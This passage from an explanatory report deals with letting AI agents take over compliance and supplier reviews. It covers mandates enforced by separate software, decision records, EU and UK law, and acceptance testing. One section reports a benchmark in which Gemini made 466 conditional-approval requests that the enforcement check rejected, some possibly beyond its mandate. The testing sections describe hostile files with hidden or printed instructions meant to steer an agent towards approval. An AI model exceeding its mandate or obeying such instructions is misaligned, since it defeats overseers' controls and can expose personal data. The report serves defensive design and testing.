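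Canale chose all of these inputs to show how the result depends on them. He didn't measure any of them in a real organisation.

Upkeep matters most when there are few cases to spread it over. In another invented example, a team handles five Integrate reviews and 95 Build reviews a month that used to average 24 hours each. Each route now needs 66 hours of upkeep a month. Work on the five Integrate cases falls from 120 hours to 108.10, but upkeep brings the total to 174.10. On the Build route, the total including upkeep falls from 2,280 hours to 820.30.

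The team saves 59% of its hours overall, so a manager who looks only at the total won't see that automating the Integrate route added hours. With the same figures, automating that route would start to save time at about 28 reviews a month. A company that buys payroll software once every few years should probably not build an agent for that purchase alone.

Even a real saving in hours may not eliminate a post. If a team of three saves 20% of its time, it still has enough work for 2.4 people, so it needs three people unless someone works part-time or takes on other work.

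A company can estimate φ before it buys anything by taking old cases with recorded hours and applying the proposed exception rule to them. It can learn how long the exceptions and checks will take only by running the system. The savings that banks and their advisers report, such as McKinsey's figure of just over 40%, are in handling time, which is only part of what a company needs to count.

The staff time needed to keep an AI tool in use is easy to overlook. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles raised their accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, but that use tended to decline in a 14-week pilot and successful adoption required continuing support from the organisation. The hours staff spend on that support belong in b_A, along with the time spent updating rules and repairing connections to data.

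## Who may authorise a decision, and who answers for it

The legal reviewer may suspend the payroll purchase, but only the head of Legal may waive the rule requiring a signed data-processing agreement. If an agent takes over the legal review, the company has to decide which of these powers to give the agent and how to stop it from using the others. The company may also have to show a supplier, an auditor or a court who made a decision and on what grounds.

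### Keeping the proposal separate from the decision

Canale distinguishes an agent's proposal from the mechanism that puts it into effect. An agent can write "approve" in its report without access to the field that releases the money. Separate software, an authorisation service, controls that field and checks each request against the mandate.

The company would store the mandate as a record that ordinary software can read. The mandate might allow the legal agent to suspend any purchase, to approve one with no open findings, and to accept a minor gap if someone agrees to close it by a set date. It would list a missing data-processing agreement as a finding the agent can't accept. If the agent then submits an approval for the payroll purchase on condition that the supplier signs later, the service rejects it whatever reasons the agent gives, and the purchase stays suspended.

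This also limits what colleagues can achieve by pressing the agent. Even if the head of HR persuades it that the agreement can wait, the mandate stays the same. The head of Legal can change the mandate, and the record shows when she did. The check works only if the agent's own account can't edit the mandate.

### Gemini's rejected requests

DGF-Bench implements this check. At some gates, an agent could ask to approve a project conditionally despite an open finding. The software granted the request only if the policy allowed someone to accept every open finding and a mandate was active for that gate and phase.

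| Conditional approvals | Gemini | Luna | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 864 | 394 | 216 |
| Requests rejected | 466 | 40 | 14 |
| Approvals used in the final decision | 398 | 353 | 202 |
| Used at the 391 gates where all three models could have had one | 391 | 347 | 201 |

The software rejected more than half of Gemini's requests, yet Gemini recorded no false approvals. The figures are per request, not per project, because an agent could ask several times at the same gate. Gemini used an approval whenever one was available, while DeepSeek did so only about half the time. The policy allowed both, since an agent could also keep the stricter decision.

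The enforcement software kept every rejected request from taking effect. In the fictional Meridian project, Gemini requested conditional approval twice. The first request left out an open finding, and the second included a finding that nobody was allowed to accept. After both rejections, Gemini correctly required rework.

Canale reports no runs without the software check, so nobody knows whether Gemini would have kept to its mandate without it, or how many of the 466 requests would have become false approvals. Some may have been harmless mistakes in filling in the request and others attempts to approve something the mandate didn't cover, but the totals don't separate the two.

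The check doesn't fully explain the absence of false approvals either. It covered only conditional approvals, so a model could still submit an unconditional "go", as DeepSeek did with its placeholder approval. Gemini's own decisions were also right at every gate. A company that copies this design should apply the check to unconditional approvals too.

A real authorisation service would also have less information than the benchmark's software. That software could detect that Gemini had left out a finding, presumably because it had the complete facts and rules for every project. In a company, the service has only the findings that a person or a program has recorded. If the legal agent doesn't detect that the agreement is missing, its request lists no open findings and the service approves it, unless the service checks the contract archive itself.

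Rejected requests are worth counting in live use, because a sudden rise could mean that a policy change has led the agent to make mistakes, or that a supplier's document is steering it towards approval. A company that records only final decisions would miss the rise.

### What the decision record must hold

Akhtar and Freeman point out that when a reviewer approves an agent's work with one click, the record shows that a person approved it but not what they checked. If the reviewer overrules the agent, the correction may stay in an email that the agent never receives, so the agent repeats the mistake on the next case. A useful record for the payroll purchase would contain at least the following.

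| Entry | Payroll purchase | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Supplier policy, version 7 | Which rule applied on that day? |
| Source version | Draft contract of 4 May | Did the parties later sign a different text? |
| Evidence | The clause that cites a missing annex; an archive search with no result | What supports the finding? |
| Mandate | The legal agent may suspend; granted by the head of Legal | Did the reviewer have the authority? |
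| Model and instructions | The version of each | Which other decisions might share the same fault? |
| Open conditions | The supplier signs the agreement; Legal checks it | What has to happen before approval, and who does it? |
| Human correction | A lawyer removed a false finding about sanctions and gave her reason | What did the person change? |

Keeping earlier versions of the policy on record protects the company as well as the supplier. Canale notes that a later change in policy can justify a different decision on the same project without making the earlier one inconsistent. Nobody can show that a policy change explains the difference if the record contains only the current policy.

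Akhtar and Freeman also want the record to be append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones. In their invented warranty case, an agent cites a service bulletin about faulty sensors. The bulletin covers machines numbered 1000 to 1999, but the machine in dispute is number 2407. The reviewer rejects the argument, and the record keeps both the argument and her reason. An auditor can then recalculate the result from the stored arguments without running a model again. Their published software isn't append-only yet, because it overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time.

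One proposal would let an agent use an earlier decision as a precedent only after someone had verified it. If the company later withdrew the precedent, the system would flag every decision that relied on it. Without these safeguards, one wrongly accepted security certificate could become the reason for accepting many more.

A decision can be bad even if its record is complete, and the recorded reasons can be untrue, as in the humanities grants case. But the record gives someone who disagrees a specific claim to dispute.

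### How an outsider can contest a decision

A supplier or customer usually hears about a decision only after it has taken effect, so they need their own procedure for contesting it.

For the payroll purchase, the company could tell the supplier that it found no signed data-processing agreement and list the places it searched. The supplier could then send the signed copy, whereas it would have nothing specific to answer if the letter cited only "non-compliance". A person with authority to reverse the suspension would check the copy, record the outcome and correct the case record so that the next gate doesn't repeat the error.

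If a supplier objects to a suspension, sending the objection back to the agent that first reviewed the case isn't enough, because the agent may repeat its mistake or accept the objection without evidence. The company should also set a deadline for answering the objection, because a small supplier can lose an order while a wrongful suspension is still under review.

### Automated decisions about individuals

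Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as refusing them credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

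An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agent's recommendation might also count as the decision if staff nearly always follow it, although the case involved two separate companies rather than an agent and a reviewer in the same organisation.

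In February 2025 the court considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A record of the kind described above would make such an explanation much easier to write.

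The UK has loosened its version of these rules. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. According to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and challenge the decisions, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

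The UK rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. This wording comes from *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, and the general rules use the same test. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, checking a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't count as involvement in any of them. A reviewer who has 24 seconds per case has hardly any chance to find a reason to change the outcome, despite having the authority to do so.

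The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, is revising its guidance to match. On 31 March it published a draft for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An organisation that claims meaningful human involvement would be wise to record, for example, how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the result.

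### The postponed EU duties and the US federal rules

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias explicitly. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

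These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaces the language model inside its agent may well lose that exemption, though the text doesn't state this. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

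Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants or decides whether a person is eligible for public benefits is likely to be high-risk. An agent that reviews payroll software, contracts or invoices generally isn't. The credit category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile individuals.

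Even where the duties apply, they generally require a person to be able to intervene, not to make every decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI but doesn't bind private companies. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and ensure human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

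### What banking and audit supervisors expect

The EU has a more specific rule for banks in its new anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which will apply from 10 July 2027. The rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), allows banks to use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or drop a customer, whether to carry out a one-off transaction, and whether to tighten or relax checks on a customer. Each decision needs "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. The AI may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks.

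The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The text uses "customer", not "individual", so a company that a bank turns away probably has these rights too. Closing an alert isn't on the list of decisions that need human intervention. A bank could therefore argue that an agent may close harmless alerts alone, but the bank would still answer for any suspicious payment the agent missed.

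The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the ICO, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, has published a paper on AI agents. According to *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), by the accountancy body ICAEW, the DRCF paper states that an organisation using an agent remains legally responsible for compliance however autonomous the agent is. It also warns of a "many hands problem", in which the maker of the model, the supplier of the system and the organisation using it share responsibility. The DRCF paper suggests traceable logs and points where a person has to check the work, but it isn't a statement of policy.

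A bank can't avoid its regulatory duties by blaming the model's maker, but it may be able to recover some of its losses if the contract allows. It needs to agree on those terms, and on its right to obtain the logs after an error, before it buys the system.

Audit guidance has focused on the person who reviews the agent's work. Wang reports that the UK's Financial Reporting Council asks reviewers to apply professional scepticism and be aware of automation bias. Participants in roundtables held by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which sets global audit standards, called human oversight non-negotiable. Neither body's document covers how the agent responds when the reviewer disagrees with it. Wang points out that the model and the role written for it determine whom the agent defers to, so an audit firm inherits that pattern of deference unless it decides who may challenge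 the agent.

### Fewer protections for company suppliers

A company has much weaker protection than an individual. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* explains that the UK rules apply only to decisions about a person. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same limit. If an agent refuses the payroll supplier without human involvement, the supplier has no right under these rules to an explanation or a human review. A self-employed bookkeeper bidding for the same work might have both rights, because a sole trader is a person.

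| | Individual facing a significant automated decision | Company selling to a private buyer | Company bidding for a public contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Yes, under EU and UK data-protection law | Usually only if a contract provides for them | Yes, for contracts that procurement law covers |
| Human review | Yes, with exceptions | Usually only if a contract provides for it | No general right |
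| Formal challenge | Data-protection regulator or court | Usually only for breach of contract or of another law | Review body or court |

Public buyers have to give bidders reasons for their decisions. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, an unsuccessful bidder can ask why the authority rejected its tender, and the authority has 15 days to reply. If the tender was admissible, the authority must also name the winner and describe the advantages of the winning offer. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, public buyers generally send each bidder a summary of how they assessed its tender, then wait at least eight working days before signing so that bidders have time to object.

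These duties apply whether a person or an agent assessed the tender. A public buyer whose agent produces only a total score will therefore struggle to comply. It could ask a model to write reasons afterwards, but those might not be the reasons for the score, and a losing bidder could use the difference in court.

Private buyers can voluntarily offer similar treatment by promising to tell suppliers which fact is missing and to have a person consider new evidence. This would cost little and would correct some of the buyers' own mistakes. Buyers might reasonably withhold details of their fraud checks, because a dishonest supplier could use them to make a better forgery.

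### Whether a named person must make the final decision

One argument for having a named person decide is the many-hands problem. If responsibility is divided between a model's maker, a software supplier and several departments, each can blame the others, whereas an affected person can at least ask a named reviewer to explain. A human reviewer can also recognise a case the policy wasn't written for. Some laws already require a person to make the decision. In Britain, when staff report a suspicion of money laundering internally, the firm's nominated officer has to consider the report and decide whether the suspicion is justified. But if an agent closes an alert and no employee sees it, there may be no internal report for the officer to consider.

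Canale, by contrast, argues that governance requires decisions, evidence and accountable authority, but doesn't require a person to do every review. An organisation can delegate a limited set of decisions to software and remain accountable for them. Requiring a signature may even weaken accountability if the signer has no time to check, because she takes the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. A signature can also conceal who decided, as it did on the humanities termination letters.

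The two sides disagree more about who has to make a decision than about who answers for it. The UK's senior managers regime already separates these roles. A bank must name the individuals responsible for areas such as financial crime, and regulators can take action against them personally, but the regime doesn't require them to decide each case. The same approach could work for an agent if the head of Legal signs its mandate, receives its error reports and can withdraw the mandate, but it would fail if she signed once and never looked at the results.

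Canale's position seems stronger for decisions that follow an explicit rule and are easy to reverse, such as suspending a purchase until a document arrives. Akhtar and Freeman's method has a person review every decision, but they too suggest that software might eventually correct trivial errors alone if it records the original value and a way to undo the change. The case for having a person decide is stronger when a decision needs discretion, seriously affects someone or can't be undone. In the payroll example, the agent could suspend the purchase, but a lawyer with time to read the file would decide whether to approve it, because the company can't take back the salary data of 400 people once the supplier has it.

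## What should be tested before an agent replaces a reviewer

Before a company lets an agent review payroll suppliers, it needs good evidence that the agent will notice a missing data-processing agreement. There seems to be no official acceptance test for this kind of review. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be tested against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and US federal agencies already have to test high-impact AI before using it. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate or requires a comparison with human reviewers, and most private companies' supplier reviews fall outside both.

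Individual authors have proposed some tests. In *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, Liang (2026) recommends that a company write its acceptance tests before it builds anything, and block the release if any critical test fails. Liang works for the software company Oracle and reports no trial of the method. Canale proposes more specific tests for governance reviews. Other steps come from no particular author but follow from failures found in experiments.

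### Defining the task and the cost of each error

Canale recommends specifying the task precisely, including where it starts and ends. "Review our suppliers" is too vague to test. A better definition would be "review software purchases under €100,000 against version 7 of the supplier policy, starting with the assembled file and ending with a recorded decision."

He also wants the test cases to include approvals, refusals, incomplete files, conflicting documents and purchases outside the agent's remit. If the company discards difficult files after the agent has failed on them, it is no longer testing the task it defined. The company can limit the agent to simpler purchases, but it then has to state which purchases it excluded.

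The company should set a limit for each kind of error before it sees any results, since it might otherwise settle on whatever limits the agent happens to meet. Liang would require a justification for any later change to a limit. For the payroll reviews, the limits might look like this:

| Error | Consequence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a purchase without a signed data-processing agreement | The supplier holds 400 people's data with no binding duty to protect it | Less than 1% of such files |
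| Suspending a purchase but overlooking an expired certificate | The fault may survive until after approval | Less than 5% of such files |
| Suspending a sound purchase | A week's delay | At most 3 percentage points above the lawyers' own rate |
| Requesting a document that is already in the file | A wasted email | At most one file in ten |

The final test also needs files that nobody used while writing the agent's instructions. Otherwise the company can't tell whether the agent has become better at reviewing or its instructions happen to suit the files used to write them.

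### Measuring the current reviewers

The Redgrave study showed that a review team's own quality check can greatly overstate the team's recall. A company that relies on such checks doesn't know what standard the agent has to meet.

The company can mix the test files into the reviewers' normal work without marking them, so that reviewers don't take extra care with them. At least three people should review each file independently. If a review takes 45 minutes, reviewing 100 files three times each takes 225 hours, so this may well be the most expensive part of the programme. The company can also use the recorded hours as the "before" figure in Canale's labour account.

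Someone then has to settle the reference decisions, and that person can be wrong too. Cormack and Grossman accept that independent judgments can be used to compare two methods doing the same task, even though those judgments aren't infallible.

A new agent often comes with new tools, which can make a comparison with human reviewers misleading. Suppose a company's lawyers find 80% of defects with their current tools, while an agent that can search the contract archive finds 92%. If the lawyers would find 90% with the same search tool, the tool accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points, and the company could get most of the benefit by giving it to the lawyers.

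Zhang and Chang (2026) make the same distinction for changes to an agent's parts in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*. Among 33 comparisons that measured completed tasks, they found only nine that documented keeping the system's response to each decision the same, and only 14 that reported the uncertainty of the difference. They didn't choose these comparisons at random, so the counts don't describe the whole field.

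### Testing whether the agent is no worse

A test on 20 files could miss even a large difference between the agent and the lawyers, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the agent is worse by more than a set margin, and the agent passes only if the results make this implausible.

Testing for a narrow margin requires many defective files. If the lawyers and the agent each miss 10% of defects, and only one of them catches the defect in 10% of defective files, the company would need about 250 defective files to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent's miss rate is at most five percentage points higher. For a margin of two points, it would need about 1,550.

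The best-known test of this kind for language models is the alternative annotator test, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). An annotator is a person who labels data, such as a lawyer who marks each file "approve" or "stop". The test compares the model with each annotator in turn and requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

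For example, three lawyers and an agent review the same 100 files. For each file, the company counts how many of the other two lawyers agree with lawyer A and how many agree with the agent. The agent gets more agreement than A on 10 files, A gets more on 14, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the agent does at least as well as A on 86% of the files, and A does at least as well as the agent on 90%.

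The company then subtracts a margin from A's figure, because the agent costs less, and tests whether the agent's figure is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, the agent easily wins against A. With a margin of 0.1 it doesn't, because 100 files leave too much uncertainty (*p* = 0.11). The company repeats this for lawyers B and C, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the agent if it wins against at least half of the lawyers (here, at least two of the three).

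Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with models such as GPT-4o. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one version of the instructions. The tasks included judging restaurant reviews and scoring images of skin lesions, but none involved compliance review. In the skin lesion task, every model passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape. A company should therefore test an agent on each type of finding separately.

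### What the annotator test can miss

The suggested margins are a poor fit for governance reviews. They are widest for experts because experts cost the most, but experts also tend to make the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if the user can justify them, and list the consequences of mistakes as a possible reason.

The test also measures agreement with people rather than correctness. When the task is to choose a category, an agent gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority's answer. If all three lawyers forget to check the dates on security certificates, an agent that checks them will lose points. Weak reviewers are also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the human reviewers agree with each other.

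Rare defects cause a more serious problem. Suppose five of the 100 files lack a signed agreement. All three lawyers notice every time, but the agent approves every file without reading it. The agent matches the lawyers on 95 files and loses on five, so it passes the basic test even with the strictest suggested margin of 0.1, despite approving all five defective files. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and propose giving more weight to the rarer answers.

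*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that avoids this problem. The test repeatedly draws random samples of the files that have three human decisions each, replaces one of the three with the agent's, and recalculates the panel's agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a panel of three, agreement may fall by at most 0.1 × (1 − the human reviewers' agreement). The agent passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

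In the example above, the lawyers agree perfectly, so the permitted drop is zero. Replacing one of them with the agent that approves everything would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.48, so the agent would fail the test.

With the newer test, different people can review different files, which suits a department where each case goes to whoever is free. The test still needs at least three human decisions per file, and about 100 files are often enough.

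Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used the best of several prompting methods. On one dataset of small images with known correct answers, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little when human reviewers hardly agree with each other. If their agreement is 0.05, an agent that answers at random lowers it to roughly 0.02 and still passes, because the permitted drop is 0.095. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A department below that level probably needs to clarify its policy before it tests any agent.

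Neither test can reveal an error that the reviewers and the agent share. If the lawyers and the agent all mistake the supplier's "Data Protection Statement" for a signed agreement, the agent's answer will match theirs. To find such errors, the company needs files whose defects it already knows.

### How many defective files the test needs

The most important limit in the payroll example is on approvals without a signed agreement. If the agent misses a share *p* of files that lack one, the probability that it catches all of *n* such files is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a miss rate of 1%, this probability falls just below 5% at 299 files. So if the agent catches the defect in all 299, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. In general, if the agent misses none of *n* defective files, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. The rate may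 still be above zero, as Liang points out about rare failures generally.

If 5% of purchases lack a signed agreement, the company would need about 6,000 random files to find 300 that lack one. At 200 software purchases a year, that would take 30 years. A test on 300 random files would include only about 15 without a signed agreement, and even if the agent caught all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

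A test that permits no misses is also hard on good agents. One that misses only one defect in 500 would pass the 299-file test just 55% of the time. The company can permit some misses if it uses more files:

| Misses permitted | Defective files needed for a 1% bound | Chance that an agent with a true miss rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The company has to choose one of these rows before the test. If it starts with 299 files and adds more whenever the agent misses one, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass.

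These calculations assume that every file is different, so running 100 files three times each doesn't count as testing 300. If the company spreads 300 defective files evenly over six kinds of defect, it has only 50 of each, and catching all 50 puts the miss rate for that kind below about 6%. It therefore makes sense to use most of the files for the defects that do the most harm.

### Seeded defects and why they may be too easy

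The practical way to get 300 defective files is to create them. The company could take 300 old purchases that it correctly approved, remove the signed data-processing agreement from each file, and count how many the agent approves.

But seeded defects may be easier to find than real ones. A deleted agreement leaves an obvious gap, while a real supplier might send an unsigned copy with "final" in its name, or an agreement signed by a different company in the same group. Testers also plant defects they already know about, and the agent's developers probably know about them too. The blatant violations in the Quebec study are an extreme example of easy-to-find defects.

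Planting a defect can also create a second one by accident. If a tester removes the signed agreement from a file but leaves an email thanking the supplier for it, the agent may notice the contradiction rather than the missing document. The conflicting dates of birth in Huyut's sanctions test were an accident of this kind.

The 1% bound therefore applies only to defects like the ones in the test. The company can make the test harder by copying defects that its reviewers missed and someone found later, for example in an audit. Someone outside the team that built the agent should plant these copies. Real defects from old files are also useful, but reviewers found most of them at the time, so they include few of the kind that reviewers tend to miss.

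The lawyers' results can show whether the seeded defects are realistic. If the lawyers find 95% of the seeded defects but only 70% of the real defects that a careful second review finds, the seeded ones are too easy to find, and the agent's score is probably too high as well.

The company also needs to test the agent on sound files, to count unnecessary suspensions. If an agent catches every defect but also flags 4% of sound files, 96% of its flags would be correct in a test with 300 defective and 300 sound files. In live work, where 5% of files are defective, only 57% of its flags would be correct.

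### Changing one thing at a time

Canale also proposes changing one detail in a file and checking whether the agent responds correctly. For these tests, experts only need to know how the decision should change, without having to agree on every finding in the file.

| Change to a payroll file that deserves approval | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replace the signed agreement with an unsigned one | Suspend the purchase and record the finding |
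| Raise the price from just below a spending limit to just above it | Apply the rule for larger purchases |
| Remove the result of the sanctions check | Request it, without guessing |
| Make the questionnaire and the contract disagree on where the supplier stores the data | Show both passages and refer the conflict to a person |
| Put the fields or documents in a different order | Make the same decision with the same findings |
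| Rewrite the supplier's answers in a plainer style without changing the facts | Make the same decision with the same findings |

The last row isn't in Canale's proposal, but it follows from the evidence that models prefer text written by other models.

A tester who changes a fact in a file has to change every copy of it. If the price rises in the contract but not in the offer, the agent should report a conflict. A model's answers can vary on identical files, so the company also needs to run the original file several times. Otherwise it might attribute a different answer to reordered fields when the answer would have changed anyway.

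When two rules conflict or a rule is unclear, the department that owns the policy should decide the correct answer. Canale warns against letting the model decide, because it would in effect be writing the company's policy.

### Repeating runs and scoring whole routes

One run per file isn't enough, because the models in Canale's benchmark sometimes passed a project on one run and failed it on another. Three runs don't prove much either. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), which tested agents that build engineering simulations, notes that three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

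To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets a particular file right at least 95% of the time, a company would need 59 successful runs in a row. At the price of Gemini's runs in Canale's benchmark, 59 runs on one file would cost about $14. Ordinary software can check the answers, because the company already knows what the defect is. The company could run the agent 59 times on each of 10 or 20 critical files and a few times on each of the others.

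Some results will be too uncertain to count as a pass or a failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for these. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs, and it succeeds in 45 out of 50, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be below the requirement. The company should then run more tests, following a plan it made beforehand, and keep the agent out of live decisions in the meantime.

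The company should also score whole routes. If failures are independent, each gate has to succeed about 99.1% of the time for 95% of six-gate routes to succeed. The route test should follow one open condition from gate to gate, as Canale proposes.

Canale also suggests a way to find out whether a bad result at the general gate comes from that gate or from earlier ones. The company runs the gate once with the agent's own earlier reviews and once with correct ones. If the result is bad only with the agent's own reviews, the problem lies in the earlier gates or in what they pass on. He hasn't run this experiment.

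### Adding hostile files and unsupported objections

The test also needs hostile files, including forged certificates and documents with hidden text, openly printed instructions, or false "corrections" to a price or date. The company should test the complete system, including its document conversion and real permissions, on a copy of its records so that a mistaken approval can't release money.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test files resemble the files the agent will review. It doesn't apply here because a dishonest supplier looks for wording that will manipulate the agent. An agent that resists 300 known attacks may fail against the next one. Even if the agent passes this test, the company still needs to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

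Wang recommends including a pressure test in acceptance testing. The company can write two versions of each objection, one without evidence and one with the signed agreement attached. The company needs both versions because an agent that never changes its decision would pass the first and fail the second.

A neutral request to check the decision can serve as a control, as in Wang's experiment. The test should also include repeated objections, which Wang left out.

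### Comparing the agent with a rule engine

An organisation considering an agent needs to know how much of its own review work a rule engine could do, as one did in Canale's benchmark. Canale proposes, but has not yet run, an experiment with four conditions that vary how the agent receives the facts and the policy.

| | Facts in a structured table | Facts in documents and company records |
|---|---|---|
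| **Policy as executable rules** | A | C |
| **Policy in ordinary prose** | B | D |

The difference between A and B measures the difficulty of interpreting the prose policy, and the difference between A and C measures the difficulty of finding the facts. Suppose an agent passes 95% of gates in A, 90% in B and 80% in C. If the two difficulties simply added up, it would pass 75% in D, where it must do both. If it passes only 60%, combining the two tasks causes extra difficulty.

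These results would help a company decide what to spend money on. A low score in C would suggest improving how it collects and records facts, and a low score in B would suggest writing the policy more precisely, which helped in Fujitsu's test.

The experiment is easy to get wrong. In C and D, the documents and records must contain every fact in the table, or some cases will have no right answer. The agent's other tools mustn't return the table, as some in the current benchmark can. The prose policy must keep every threshold and exception, and the list of possible findings mustn't reveal the rules. The scoring must accept a correct quotation from a contract in place of one from the table.

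Canale would include a rule engine in the comparison, along with whatever process extracts the facts for it. For the payroll reviews, that process could be a junior employee filling in a ten-field form. If the form and a rule engine catch as many defects as the agent does in D, and take no more staff time, the company doesn't need the agent for this task.

The comparison can also expose faults in the test, as the simple rule did in Huyut's study.

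### From shadow running to live decisions

The next step is shadow running, which Canale also recommends. The agent reviews live purchases, but its decisions have no effect and the lawyers still make their own. They should record their decisions before they see the agent's.

Shadow running can't replace the test with seeded defects, because at 200 purchases a year, three months would produce about 50 files, of which two or three would be defective. Shadow running can show whether the agent copes with real scans, slow databases and late attachments, and how often it refers a case to a person. An expert should examine every case where the agent and the lawyer disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree, because both may have missed the same defect.

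Shadow running doesn't show that the agent saves work either, because people still do all the reviews. The company can measure the work saved only after it hands some decisions to the agent. It might first let the agent suspend purchases, and then let it approve purchases under €5,000 that involve no personal data. The mandate should state these limits, and software should enforce them.

After the handover, the company needs to keep checking cases that the agent approved, because nobody else will look at them. Random samples are useful for finding unexpected problems, but they are slow to reveal a decline in the agent's performance. If the agent handles 1,000 purchases a month, of which 50 are defective, and a software update raises its miss rate to 10%, it would wrongly approve about five purchases a month. A random sample of 60 of that month's approvals would have about a 27% chance of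 including at least one of them.

If the company instead adds 20 seeded files to the agent's work each month, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one miss. It has to withdraw these files before anyone acts on them. Using both methods makes sense because seeded files test only for defects that someone thought to plant.

The company should write its stopping rules before the handover. Canale proposes a set response, such as containing the problem and passing cases to people, if the agent makes an unauthorised commitment, reports an important finding without support or loses track of an open condition, or if a required source fails. A lasting decline in quality would stop any expansion, even if the agent were handling more cases. For the payroll reviews, one approval without a signed agreement should be enough to suspend the agent's power to approve and have someone re-check its recent approvals.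 The company can use these rules only if it still has enough reviewers to take the cases back.

The law requires parts of this step for some systems. For example, the US federal rules require monitoring, and the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop the system.

After any change to the model, the policy or a source of facts, the agent needs new tests before it continues under its old mandate. Canale recommends repeating the checks that the change could affect. A new connection to the contract archive mainly requires tests with changed and missing facts. A new policy version can make old reference decisions wrong, so someone has to update them before testing. A new model requires the whole test programme, including the hostile files, because newer models don't always resist injection better. The company should therefore require its software supplier to announce model changes in advance.

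Liang recommends turning every failure in live use into a permanent test. If the agent once accepted an agreement that the wrong company had signed, that file goes into the test set, and every later version of the agent has to get it right. The company should also keep adding new files, since developers may gradually adapt the agent to the old ones.

### The tests and their pass conditions

The numerical limits below are examples for the payroll reviews.

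| Test | Failure it detects | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
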